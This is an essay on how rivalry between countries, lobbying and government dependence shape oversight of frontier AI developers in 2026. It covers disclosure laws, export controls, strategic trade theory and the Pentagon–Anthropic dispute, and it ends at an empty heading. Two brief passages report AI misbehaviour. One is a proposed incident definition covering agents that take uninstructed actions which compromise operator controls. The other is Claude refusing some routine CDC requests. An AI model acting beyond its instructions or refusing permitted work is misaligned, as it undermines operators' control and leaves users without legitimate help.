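# How rivalry between countries and slow government shape the oversight of strategic AI developers

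## Strategic AI developers and the ways governments oversee them

A strategic AI developer is a company whose most capable AI systems a government treats as important to national security or economic power. At the end of 2026, few companies fit this description. Most are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Chinese ones include DeepSeek and Alibaba. These companies build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. A government usually wants its developers to be strong because other countries have them too, but it also has to keep their products from doing harm, which can mean slowing the companies down. Rivalry between countries may lead governments to give more weight to strength, and slow procedure, lobbying and lawsuits can delay a safety rule even when officials want one.

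### What makes a developer strategic

Cyber capability is the clearest reason. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own, on a restricted basis. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, Mythos led the second Trump administration to consider, for the first time, having the government review models before release. The alarm is understandable, because the vulnerabilities such a model finds in an adversary's software can also exist in software used at home.

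Intelligence agencies also use the developers' models. Nextgov, which published *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* by Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), also reported in June that parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to Mythos 5 during a supply chain dispute with Anthropic. The director of national intelligence leads the Super Intelligence Force, the federal AI task force that President Trump created in October, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer sits on it. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes a critic of those appointments, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, who thinks they turn model safety into a national security matter, with the discretion and secrecy that go with it.

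According to CSIS, only a handful of firms have the computing resources, expertise and fundraising ability to keep working at the frontier. When the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, resigned in November 2026, the market reaction showed how much of an economy can depend on one AI company. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the fall in Nvidia's market value over the following days at roughly $1 trillion.

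The small number of firms itself affects oversight. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a Brussels research centre whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, points out that a government can watch a few companies more easily than many, but that a few powerful companies also bargain with it on more equal terms and can capture it, steering its rules towards their own interests. The paper also notes that the industry as a whole is less concentrated than its top layer.

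A strategic developer is not automatically a national champion, which is a domestic company that a government favours because it competes for the country abroad. Anthropic was clearly strategic in 2026, but the US government still had a dispute with the company and ordered it to cut off foreign users' access to its best models.

### The instruments of oversight, from weakest to strongest

Oversight means a public body's power to learn what a developer does, judge it, and require changes or impose penalties. Much of what is called oversight includes only the power to learn and judge.

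In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI) has voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An executive order of June 2026 added a 30-day window in which developers may show national security agencies their most cyber-capable models before launch, but it gives the government no authority to approve or block anything, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finished the framework for this testing in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). CAISI's annual budget is $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Associated Press found that it had no permanent director and had stopped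 publishing its research, so outsiders cannot tell what it has learned.

Disclosure duties require companies to tell the public how they manage risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, obliges large developers to publish a safety framework that sets out which severe harms they look for, how they test for them and what they do when they find them. The heavier duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by a Carnegie Endowment team that included Ziosi, describes an evidence dilemma, in which an early rule may lock in a bad policy and a late one may leave people exposed, and presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting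 point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The weakness of this approach is that companies write their own frameworks. New York's version of the law allows penalties against a large developer that breaks its framework, but a developer can reduce that risk by promising little.

Incident-reporting rules set different deadlines in different jurisdictions. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives a developer 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe a critical safety incident occurred, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The developer cannot wait for its own investigation to finish, and it has only 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California ordinarily allows 15 days, but 24 hours in urgent cases. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies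 can choose to sign, bases the deadline on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for lesser harms.

This oversight requires agreement on what counts as an incident. In October three US agencies proposed a definition for cases where the AI system causes the incident rather than being its target. Under this definition, an incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the voluntary practices that accompany the definition. The same day, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the federal task force had told AI laboratories to report rogue behaviour.

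In an audit, an outsider checks what the company has reported. Lawmakers have found audit requirements hard to enact. According to CSIS, one was added to the California bill in July 2025 but was removed from the final text, and New York dropped a similar clause after fierce opposition. Illinois kept its requirement, which MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes as the main difference between three otherwise nearly identical laws. The first annual audits begin in 2028. Six companies also promised to use external auditors in a voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September; CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives 31 December 2026 as the date for hiring them.

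Under a licensing system, a company may not release a model until a public body approves it. No US statute requires this for AI. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) remarks that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. This could be true even though an executive order confers no power to block a launch, because companies may comply when asked. OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited the model to vetted partners, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman accepted the case for testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". Informal licensing of this kind has no published criteria and gives companies no way to appeal.

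Liability applies after harm has occurred, by letting the injured party claim damages. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. New York's law does not create a private right to sue over violations, but it does not affect other legal claims.

New York's attorney general can seek fines even if no one has been harmed, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company subject to these fines, $3 million is about 0.6 percent of a year's revenue, and for the largest it is negligible. Fines of this size influence companies mainly through publicity.

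Governments' strongest instrument is an order to stop, and the clearest American example came from export law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered Anthropic's own staff abroad, and the company switched both models off worldwide. Commerce restored access for some trusted US organisations after two weeks and lifted the controls on 30 June, once Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first major use of US export control law against AI models themselves. California's failed SB 1047 of 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but CSIS finds no such duty in the newer safety bills of California,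 Illinois, Michigan or New York. The federal drafts of December 2026 would bring back a power to halt, but would give it to the government.

### From a risk to an enforced rule

A new rule normally passes through seven steps. A risk appears, officials learn of it, a body with jurisdiction takes it up, someone drafts a rule, interested parties contest the draft, courts review the result, and an agency enforces it. Regulatory lag is the time from when the risk appears to the first day an agency can enforce a binding rule against it. The end of this period is usually easy to date, but the start is harder. For example, one could date the risk of AI-run cyberattacks to Mythos in April 2026, to the July incident in which AI agents entered the platform Hugging Face without authorisation, or to warnings years older than either.

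Delays in oversight begin when officials have to learn of the risk. They depend on the companies for facts, and a testing office as small as CAISI cannot supply the facts they lack. Rivalry between countries adds to the problem, because a government that regards a model's abilities as a national secret has a reason to keep its findings from the public.

Disputes over jurisdiction can stall a rule even if no company acts to stop it. Lau and colleagues note that after the November 2026 midterm elections, some incoming committee leaders in Congress lobbied against a select panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

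Lobbying takes place while a rule is being drafted and while it is being contested, and in practice these stages overlap. An early version of the June executive order gave the government 90 days with a model before release. According to an adviser cited in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), Trump put off signing the order after industry pushback, including from the investor David Sacks, his former AI adviser. The signed order allows 30 days. Rivalry between countries provides the argument for looser rules at this stage. CSIS reads the administration's AI policy as a plan to win a race against China by removing regulation the administration considers burdensome.

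At the review step, a lawsuit can lead a court to issue an injunction, an order that forbids enforcement of a law. Governments can also ask for injunctions. A presidential order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge US state AI laws, and Bracewell's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the larger body that absorbed it in the autumn. Delay also hampers deregulation. The same order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, but according to National Law Review, the list was still unfinished in May.

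New laws take time to come into force, so how quickly a government can respond to a new risk depends largely on the powers it already has. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and the governor signed it that December, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, about a year and a half after the vote. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. By contrast, the order against Anthropic came about two months after Mythos appeared, because the government could use existing export law instead of drafting a new one.

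### What binds frontier developers in December 2026

The dates for the American entries in the table come from Tam's *United States*, which also confirms that the federal measures remain voluntary. The European dates come from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

| Jurisdiction | Binding obligations |
|---|---|
| United States, federal | No frontier AI statute; export control and consumer protection law apply |
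| United States, state laws | California: safety frameworks and incident reports since January 2026. New York: similar duties from January 2027. Illinois: yearly audits from 2028 |
| European Union | Documentation and copyright duties since August 2025, with evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and security for the largest models; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI statute; general law applies, and model testing is voluntary |
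| China | Security assessment and algorithm filing for many generative AI services open to the public, under interim measures of August 2023 |

The rules in the table are strict about different things. China's interim measures apply to services offered to the public, so they do not cover a model that a company uses only internally. New York, by contrast, will require large developers to submit regular summaries of the catastrophic risks of internal use. The EU duties start at a tenth of the training computation that the American ones do, and they cover a wider set of harms.

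Federal oversight could change quickly. Federal Trade Commission investigators are already using existing law against several AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) reports that in November California made further recommendations, including safety standards and emergency responses, to close what it regards as a federal gap.

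### Favouring a company and failing to regulate it

An empty row in such a table sometimes means that the government is protecting its national champions. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the US vice president openly preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. But a government can favour a company, giving it help or leniency it would not give to others, and still regulate it. CERRE puts China in this category, with firms that serve industrial policy and submit to strong state control. The US government did something similar with Nvidia in November 2026, when President Trump pressed the board to reinstate its chief executive and the Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad.

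A government may also lack rules for AI developers for reasons other than favouritism. Britain has no frontier AI statute, but a wish to shield a domestic giant explains little about why. CERRE groups Britain with countries where private power is largely in foreign hands and which prefer soft law. Such a wish does not fully explain inaction in Congress either, where a dispute over committee jurisdiction can stop a bill from being written whether or not anyone wants to spare OpenAI. Showing favouritism requires more specific evidence than a missing rule, such as an exemption that only one firm can use or a regulator that drops a case after a call from a senior official.

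## What a government gains from a strong domestic developer

A government that favours an AI developer usually has reasons it can state in public. The company may earn money abroad, strengthen the armed forces, give the government leverage over countries that use the company's product, bring investment and jobs, or influence the technical standards that others follow. These gains reach different people at different times, and often not the people who bear the risk.

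### What the government hopes to get

Money from foreign customers goes first to the company, its staff and its shareholders, some of whom live abroad. The treasury gets its share later, through taxes on wages and on any taxable profit the company makes. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, notes that the United States has a digital trade surplus and that AI exports make up a large share of it. If the government has put in public money, taxpayers lose when the company fails. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection of essays critical of such policies, uses the term "de-risking state" for a government that creates a lucrative market for private investors and takes on most of the real risk itself.

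The armed forces and intelligence agencies gain a military and cyber advantage as soon as they have access to the model, but how long it lasts is less clear. Abiri (2025) notes in the law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The performance gap is only a rough guide to military value, and a lead of a few months may matter a great deal to an agency that wants to find holes in an adversary's software first. The risk falls on everyone who runs the same software, including people in the agency's own country.

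A strong domestic developer gives a government leverage over other countries that fear losing access to its models. Chavez (2024), in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, quotes Australia's national science agency, which worried that foreign models might be "made too costly, inaccessible or abruptly changed in some way". The export order of June 2026, after which Anthropic switched off two models worldwide, showed that access can end suddenly. Diplomats benefit from this leverage only when they can credibly threaten to cut off access, and each threat gives customers a reason to look elsewhere. If the government carries out the threat, its own company loses sales and users abroad lose the service. Partly to guard against losing access, Singapore has spent about $52 million on SEA-LION, a family of models for 11 Southeast Asian languages. The first version did better than GPT-4 at judging the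 emotional tone of text in those languages but much worse overall, so a country with such a model still depends on foreign developers for harder work.

A strong domestic developer brings investment and jobs to the places where it builds and hires, often before its models make any profit. According to Chavez, Canada's government fears that a shortage of computing power will drive its researchers to other countries. Governments also have an economic reason to want the industry nearby. Krugman (1987), in *Is Free Trade Passé?*, explains that firms cannot keep all the knowledge they create to themselves, and that some of it spreads mainly by personal contact, which keeps it local, as in Silicon Valley. But the developer's growth hurts other industries, which have to compete with it for the same engineers and capital. Governments differ enormously in how much they can spend to support AI development.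 Aaronson puts US federal spending on AI research at an estimated $3.1 billion in 2024, the year Saudi Arabia announced $40 billion for AI developers at home and abroad.

Influence over standards, the specifications and practices that other builders follow, takes longest to acquire and may last longest. Chavez observes that a country with its own model can take part in international negotiations as a developer instead of a customer. Models can also carry the assumptions in their training data across borders. When asked about National Day, a 2023 model from Taiwan's national academy gave the date as 1 October, which is China's national day. Training data from China probably contributed to the mistake. The company whose practice becomes the standard benefits most because its competitors have to adapt, and users abroad have to live with choices they had little say in.

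### Strategic trade theory

Economists have a formal theory of the first of these motives, profits earned abroad. Ordinary trade theory gives no reason to subsidise exports, because taxpayers end up paying for foreigners to buy cheaply. Brander and Spencer (1984), in the working paper *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry*, found an exception in markets with so few firms that the price stays above the cost of making one more unit. Each extra sale is then profitable, and a government would like a domestic firm to make it.

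Their model has one domestic firm and one foreign firm, which make the same product and sell all of it in a third country. Governments set subsidies first, and then each firm chooses how much to produce, taking the other's output as given. Suppose that the home government pays its firm *s* for every unit. The firm's costs fall, so it produces more, and the foreign firm responds to the lower price by producing less. The country's gain is the firm's profit minus the subsidy bill, and a small increase in *s* changes this gain by

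*x* · *p′* · (d*y*/d*s*) − *s* · (d*x*/d*s*)

where *x* is the home firm's output, *y* is the foreign firm's output, and *p′* is the change in price when firms sell one more unit. When there is no subsidy yet, *s* is zero and the second term disappears. The first term is positive, because *p′* and d*y*/d*s* are both negative. A small subsidy therefore makes the country richer, and it does so entirely by causing the foreign rival to retreat. The payment itself only moves money from taxpayers to the firm. If there were no foreign rival, the best subsidy in this model would be zero.

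Krugman illustrates the same idea with a hypothetical 150-seat passenger aircraft. Boeing and Airbus can each build it, but the world market has room for only one producer. The table gives each company's profit and, in brackets, Airbus's profit with a European subsidy of 10.

| | Airbus produces | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing produces | Boeing −5, Airbus −5 (5) | Boeing 100, Airbus 0 |
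| Boeing stays out | Boeing 0, Airbus 100 (110) | Boeing 0, Airbus 0 |

Boeing has a head start, so it can commit to production first. Without a subsidy, Boeing builds, Airbus stays out to avoid losing 5, and Boeing earns 100. If Europe promises Airbus 10 for building the aircraft, whatever Boeing does, Airbus would make 5 even against Boeing. Boeing can no longer keep Airbus out and would lose 5 by competing, so it decides not to build. Airbus then earns 110, of which 10 comes from European taxpayers and 100 is profit that Boeing would otherwise have made. The subsidy only works if Europe promises it before Boeing commits and Boeing believes the promise.

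The result also depends on numbers that a government may not know. If Boeing's costs were low enough for it to earn 5 even with Airbus in the market, it would produce whether or not Airbus did. The subsidy would still bring Airbus in, but Airbus would lose 5 before counting the subsidy, leaving Europe 5 poorer than if it had done nothing. Krugman doubts that governments can know these figures, or even how the firms compete. He cites work by Eaton and Grossman in which the best policy changes from an export subsidy to an export tax when firms compete by setting prices instead of quantities.

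The real history of Airbus was messier than the example. According to *The Return of Industrial Policy in Data* (Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024), European support from 1970 onwards created a viable competitor to the American manufacturers. But Boeing stayed in the market, both sides paid large subsidies, and economists still disagree about whether consumers gained overall.

The theory also holds only if the large profit lasts. If a market can support four or five firms, competition will eliminate most of that profit, and a subsidy will mainly lower prices for foreign customers. It is hard to say whether AI is such a market. Frontier models cost so much that few companies can build them, which strengthens the argument for subsidies. But if foreign developers can catch up within months, as Abiri believes, a government may be paying for a lead that disappears before it earns much.

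### A relaxed safety rule as a subsidy

A government could also provide the 10 in Krugman's example by waiving a safety rule. Suppose a European rule requires Airbus to spend 10 on tests, and Europe waives it. Airbus's profits change exactly as they did with the subsidy, and Boeing stays out. The treasury spends nothing, but the public now bears the risk of an accident that the tests would have prevented. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 100 and the damage would be 5,000, the expected damage is 50. Europe still gains overall, because Airbus's profit is 110. If Boeing had stayed in the market, though, Europe would have gained only 5 in profit for the same expected damage.

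That 50 does not appear in any budget. Legislators vote on a cash subsidy, auditors can add it up, and trade agreements may restrict it. A government can avoid these checks by waiving a rule or never writing one. But its exposure is then harder to limit than with a grant of 10, which is capped at that amount, because an accident can cost more than anyone expected.

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that this belief assumes a lead in AI lasts, regulation slows companies down a lot, and speed without safeguards makes a country safer on balance. He disputes that regulation slows companies much, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can even speed up development. Much of the research behind this concerns environmental regulation, so it may not carry over to AI. But if he is right, waiving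 a rule helps the developer less than officials think, because the hidden subsidy is only as large as the cost of complying.

Some rules burden developers much more than others. A large developer can presumably write and publish a safety framework, as California requires, without much difficulty. Delaying a release does more harm to a company whose competitors are about to launch, which may be why the industry objected to a 90-day government review before release.

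Relaxing a rule is also a less precise way to help domestic developers than paying a subsidy. If the rule covers every model sold in the country, foreign developers benefit too. A rule about how companies test and use models internally applies mainly to domestic developers, so relaxing it favours them more.

Strategic trade theory can predict rules that are too strict as well as rules that are too weak. In *Strategic Environmental Policy and International Trade*, Ulph found that when firms compete on price, governments acting strategically would set environmental rules that were too strict. A strict rule raises the domestic firm's costs and therefore its price, which lets the foreign firm charge more too, and both can earn more. AI developers compete partly by building computing capacity in advance, which resembles competition over quantity, and partly by cutting prices. The theory alone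 therefore cannot show that a government gains by relaxing safety rules, even if the government ignores the resulting harm.

### Why the gain can look larger than it is

Part of the problem is timing. Machado Parente, Baquie and colleagues (2025), in *Industrial Policies and Firm Performance*, found that when a government adds a subsidy that discriminates against foreign firms, output and productivity in the industry rise by about 1 percent after one or two years, but the gains then fade. A politician who introduces such a subsidy a year or two before an election can campaign on the improvement. Evenett and colleagues found more industrial policy in countries with an election coming up, although they describe this analysis as exploratory. Dropping a safety requirement also brings the benefit first, because companies save money immediately while any resulting accident may happen years later.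 Keeping the requirement is harder to defend to voters because nobody can point to a disaster that it prevented.

Much of the harm may also fall on people who cannot vote in the country that made the decision. An attacker can use an American model against a hospital in Brazil or a bank in Kenya, and the US government has little electoral reason to count those losses. The strategic trade model similarly includes the domestic firm's extra profit but leaves out what the foreign firm loses. Aaronson describes some AI policies as "beggar thy neighbour", a term the economist Joan Robinson used for policies that benefit one country at the expense of the rest.

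Officials also get much of their information from the companies they are deciding whether to help. To fill in a table like Krugman's for AI, a government would need to know how much a developer could earn, how close its rivals are and how much a rule would cost it. The developer knows most of this better than anyone in government, and it benefits if the answers lead to leniency. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google told the government that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition, according to Abiri. Both claims might be true, but CAISI is too small to check much of what companies tell the government.

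Companies have more reason to press their case than the public has to resist it. Krugman notes that interventions like these typically give large benefits to a few people and spread the costs over many, so the beneficiaries have more knowledge and influence than the losers. He cites American policy on sugar and lumber as a warning. The imbalance is probably greater for AI safety, because the public can't see safety risks as easily as consumers can see the price of sugar.

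### How favoured firms have performed

Researchers have tested whether government support makes firms stronger, although none of the studies here is about frontier AI developers. Machado Parente and colleagues used data on 2 million firms in 38 countries from 2011 to 2018. They knew which industries governments had targeted but not which firms received money, so their averages include firms that received none and probably understate the effect on recipients. After three years, firms' capital was still more than 1 percent higher, but the productivity gains had faded. Removing trade barriers was associated with gains in output and productivity of 1 to 2 percent after two years.

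Output rose by about 2 percent in the first year at young firms, compared with 0.5 percent at old ones. Frontier AI developers include several young companies, so this is some support for favouring them, but their size weakens the case. *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues, 2019) studied investment subsidies that depended on European rules about which areas could receive them. Changes in those rules allowed the researchers to separate the effect of the subsidies from conditions in the areas that received them. Raising the maximum subsidy by ten percentage points increased manufacturing employment by 10 percent, but only because small firms grew. Large firms took the money without expanding, and productivity did not improve.

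An earlier version of the paper, *The Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, estimated that the policy created jobs for only $6,300 each. But the effect disappeared in larger firms, such as those with more than 150 employees, and the leading AI developers are far larger than that. This is probably because large firms can already raise money for the investments they want to make. That is especially true of frontier developers, which stay ahead of smaller competitors partly because they can raise money.

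Subsidies do not reliably produce inventions either. *Shaping Innovation* (Baquié, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found no average increase in domestic patent applications over four years. It did find increases in some areas where markets may work badly, including infant industries and low-carbon technology. Advocates of AI subsidies could argue that AI is an infant industry too. Patents are also a poor measure of progress for companies that keep their methods secret.

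China's shipbuilding programme shows that a government can raise its industry's market share and still get a poor return. China's share of world ship orders rose from 14 percent in 2003 to 53 percent in 2009, while Japan's fell from 32 to 10 percent, according to VoxChina's *Industrial Policy*. Government support totalled 624 billion yuan ($96.2 billion) between 2006 and 2013, and more than two-thirds of it helped new shipyards enter the industry, according to the Cato Institute's *Industrial Policy Implementation*. In the study behind these figures, also called *Industrial Policy Implementation*, Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025) combined firm-level data with a model of how shipyards enter, invest and leave. They concluded that the policy greatly increased China's market share but earned low returns, created idle capacity and lowered ship prices worldwide.

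Officials also struggled to choose the right companies. The government later drew up a "white list" of shipyards to support, but *Industrial policy* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2019) found that the list left out the most efficient firms.

Even so, the programme may have made some sense for China as a whole, because cheaper shipping helped its exporters. Support for AI could have a similar benefit, because many other industries use it. Jakubik, Jaumotte and colleagues (2026) report in *Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively* that support works better when it goes to the suppliers of an input than to the makers of the final product. This is perhaps the best economic argument for helping an AI developer. It is a weaker argument for protecting one from competition, because other businesses benefit from a cheap and capable model whichever company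 built it.

Jakubik and colleagues find that industrial policy generally brings modest and temporary gains, mostly in sectors that were already competitive. They estimate that better institutions and regulation can raise output in inefficient industries by up to 10 percent over the medium term, five times the gain from industrial policy. A government that wants a stronger economy therefore has alternatives to favouring particular companies, but these may do little for a government that mainly wants a military advantage.

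### Retaliation and power at home

A subsidy is much less attractive if the other country responds with its own. Brander and Spencer found that when both governments can subsidise, both do, and both end up worse off than if neither had. In a simple version of their model, two firms from different countries sell to a third country, and the price starts 12 above the cost of a unit and falls by 1 with every unit that either firm sells. Without subsidies, each firm sells 4 units and each country earns 16. If one government pays the best subsidy for its own country, 3 per unit, that country earns 18 after paying for the subsidy and the other earns 9. If both governments subsidise, they settle on 2.4 per unit and each country earns about 11.5, while the third country gets cheaper goods at their expense. Governments can similarly leave each other worse off by weakening safety rules.

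Governments often subsidise a product soon after a rival does. Evenett and colleagues studied subsidies by China, the European Union and the United States from 2021 to 2023. When one of them subsidised a product, there was on average a 73.8 percent chance that another would subsidise the same product within a year. Some of those subsidies would have happened anyway, so the figure overstates deliberate retaliation. But Jakubik, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Industrial Policy since the Great Financial Crisis*, also found that retaliation and geopolitical risk have played a larger part in industrial policy since 2020.

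Governments can also retaliate with tariffs. In the dispute over Airbus and Boeing, the World Trade Organization authorised countermeasures of $7.5 billion a year in the Airbus case and $4.0 billion in the Boeing case, and the two sides later agreed to scale back their subsidies and withdraw the countermeasures. VoxChina's *Industrial Policy and Retaliatory Protection under the WTO* reports that when Chinese firms asked foreign authorities to set their tariffs individually, their tariffs rose by about two points for every extra percentage point of subsidy. Such tariffs can cancel out what a firm gains from subsidies at home. Machado Parente and colleagues similarly found in their data that subsidies had a weaker effect on output if geopolitically distant countries protected the same industry.

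Favouring a company also makes it more powerful at home. The AI Now Institute argues that current AI policies mostly strengthen private companies, many of them American, even when governments present them as spreading access to AI. For example, a US pilot programme to give researchers computing power invited AI companies to donate resources, so the public alternative still depended partly on those companies. A government that wants a national champion may also hesitate to break up a dominant company or stop it from buying a rival.

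The European Union's AI Act shows how support for domestic companies can affect a safety law. The French and German governments backed the 2023 funding rounds of Mistral and Aleph Alpha, two European developers, according to Chavez. Late that year, France, Germany and Italy warned during negotiations over the Act that regulation could hold back European AI. Max von Thun argues in an essay for the AI Now Institute that the wish for European champions led some policymakers to actively undermine the Act's safeguards. The Act still passed, but the governments' interest in these companies gave them a reason to ask for less regulation.

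A government can reduce some of these dangers by supporting several companies and making them compete. Evenett and colleagues note that some economists attribute the success of industrial policy in East Asia partly to competition and accountability for the firms that received help. Competition also matters for oversight, because a government with only one capable developer has no other supplier if that company refuses a safety condition.

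## When the government depends on the company it oversees

Governments also buy models from the developers they oversee. Once an army or an intelligence agency relies on a model, any order that restricts the model also restricts the government. But a large customer can also make demands by threatening to buy elsewhere. Both effects appeared in the US government's dispute with Anthropic in 2026, when the government used its power as a customer to try to remove two safety limits.

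### How buying a model weakens oversight

A government has few substitutes for a frontier model, and even fewer that can run on classified networks. National Law Review reports that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on those networks. The company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A competitor without clearance could not have replaced Anthropic quickly, no matter how good its model was.

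Switching AI suppliers is expensive even when there is a replacement. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, since 2024, and contractors had built it into products they sold to the government. When President Trump ordered all agencies to stop using it in February 2026, he gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Trade associations told the court that their members would have to re-engineer products to keep their military contracts. After the ban, the health department told staff to find out what depended on Claude, which suggests that it did not have a complete list.

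Agencies also rely on the company's staff. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before releasing it outside the company. It later advised several agencies on how to use the model. Officials need this help, but if they learn about a model mainly from its seller, they may not know which questions to ask about its dangers.

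The fear of losing access is greatest in a crisis. In April, during the war with Iran, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic (D.C. Circuit, *Order*, 2026). The judges did not want to manage how the military obtained "vital AI technology" during a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. A safety regulator would face a similar problem if it found a serious fault in a model that the armed forces were using. The military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after its talks with the company had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

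None of this proves that dependence has stopped a regulator from acting. The Commerce Department's export order in June covered models that government agencies used, though the department soon made exceptions and lifted the order within three weeks. Dependence may more often lead a government to shorten its restrictions or make exceptions than to avoid restrictions altogether.

Sometimes the same official both buys from an AI developer and oversees it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, negotiated with Anthropic over the use of Claude and sits on the Super Intelligence Force. An official in that position has to decide how to treat safety problems in products his own department may want to use.

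### What a large customer can demand

The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years. But Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures, if left fully in place, could cut its 2026 revenue alone by several billion dollars. Most of the government's power therefore came from its influence over other customers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company working with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on civilian work. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about what working with it could mean for them, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

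A government could use this power to make AI safer. It could refuse to buy a model until outsiders had tested it, or require the supplier to report accidents. A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In the Anthropic dispute, however, the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on what it could do with the model.

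### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic won the $200 million agreement in July 2025. Its usage policy for the Pentagon was already looser than its policy for ordinary customers and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

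That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and agree to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's AI contracts.

The dispute became more serious after the US operation in January that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic had raised concerns about Claude's use in an overseas operation, and press reports that the company submitted to the court identified it as the Maduro operation. The California court found the incident less serious. An unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a conversation with a software supplier, but the government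 did not identify anything the company did to stop it, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would let agencies exclude it as a supplier on the grounds that its product endangers government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies' production for national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the two limits. So he was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

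Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and the ban on dealings with military contractors.

The formal determination followed on 3 March, under two laws. It relied on a four-page memo that Michael had signed the day before, which called the company hostile and the risk unacceptable. But on the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, officials were discussing ways to work with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it.

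### Who should control a model in military use

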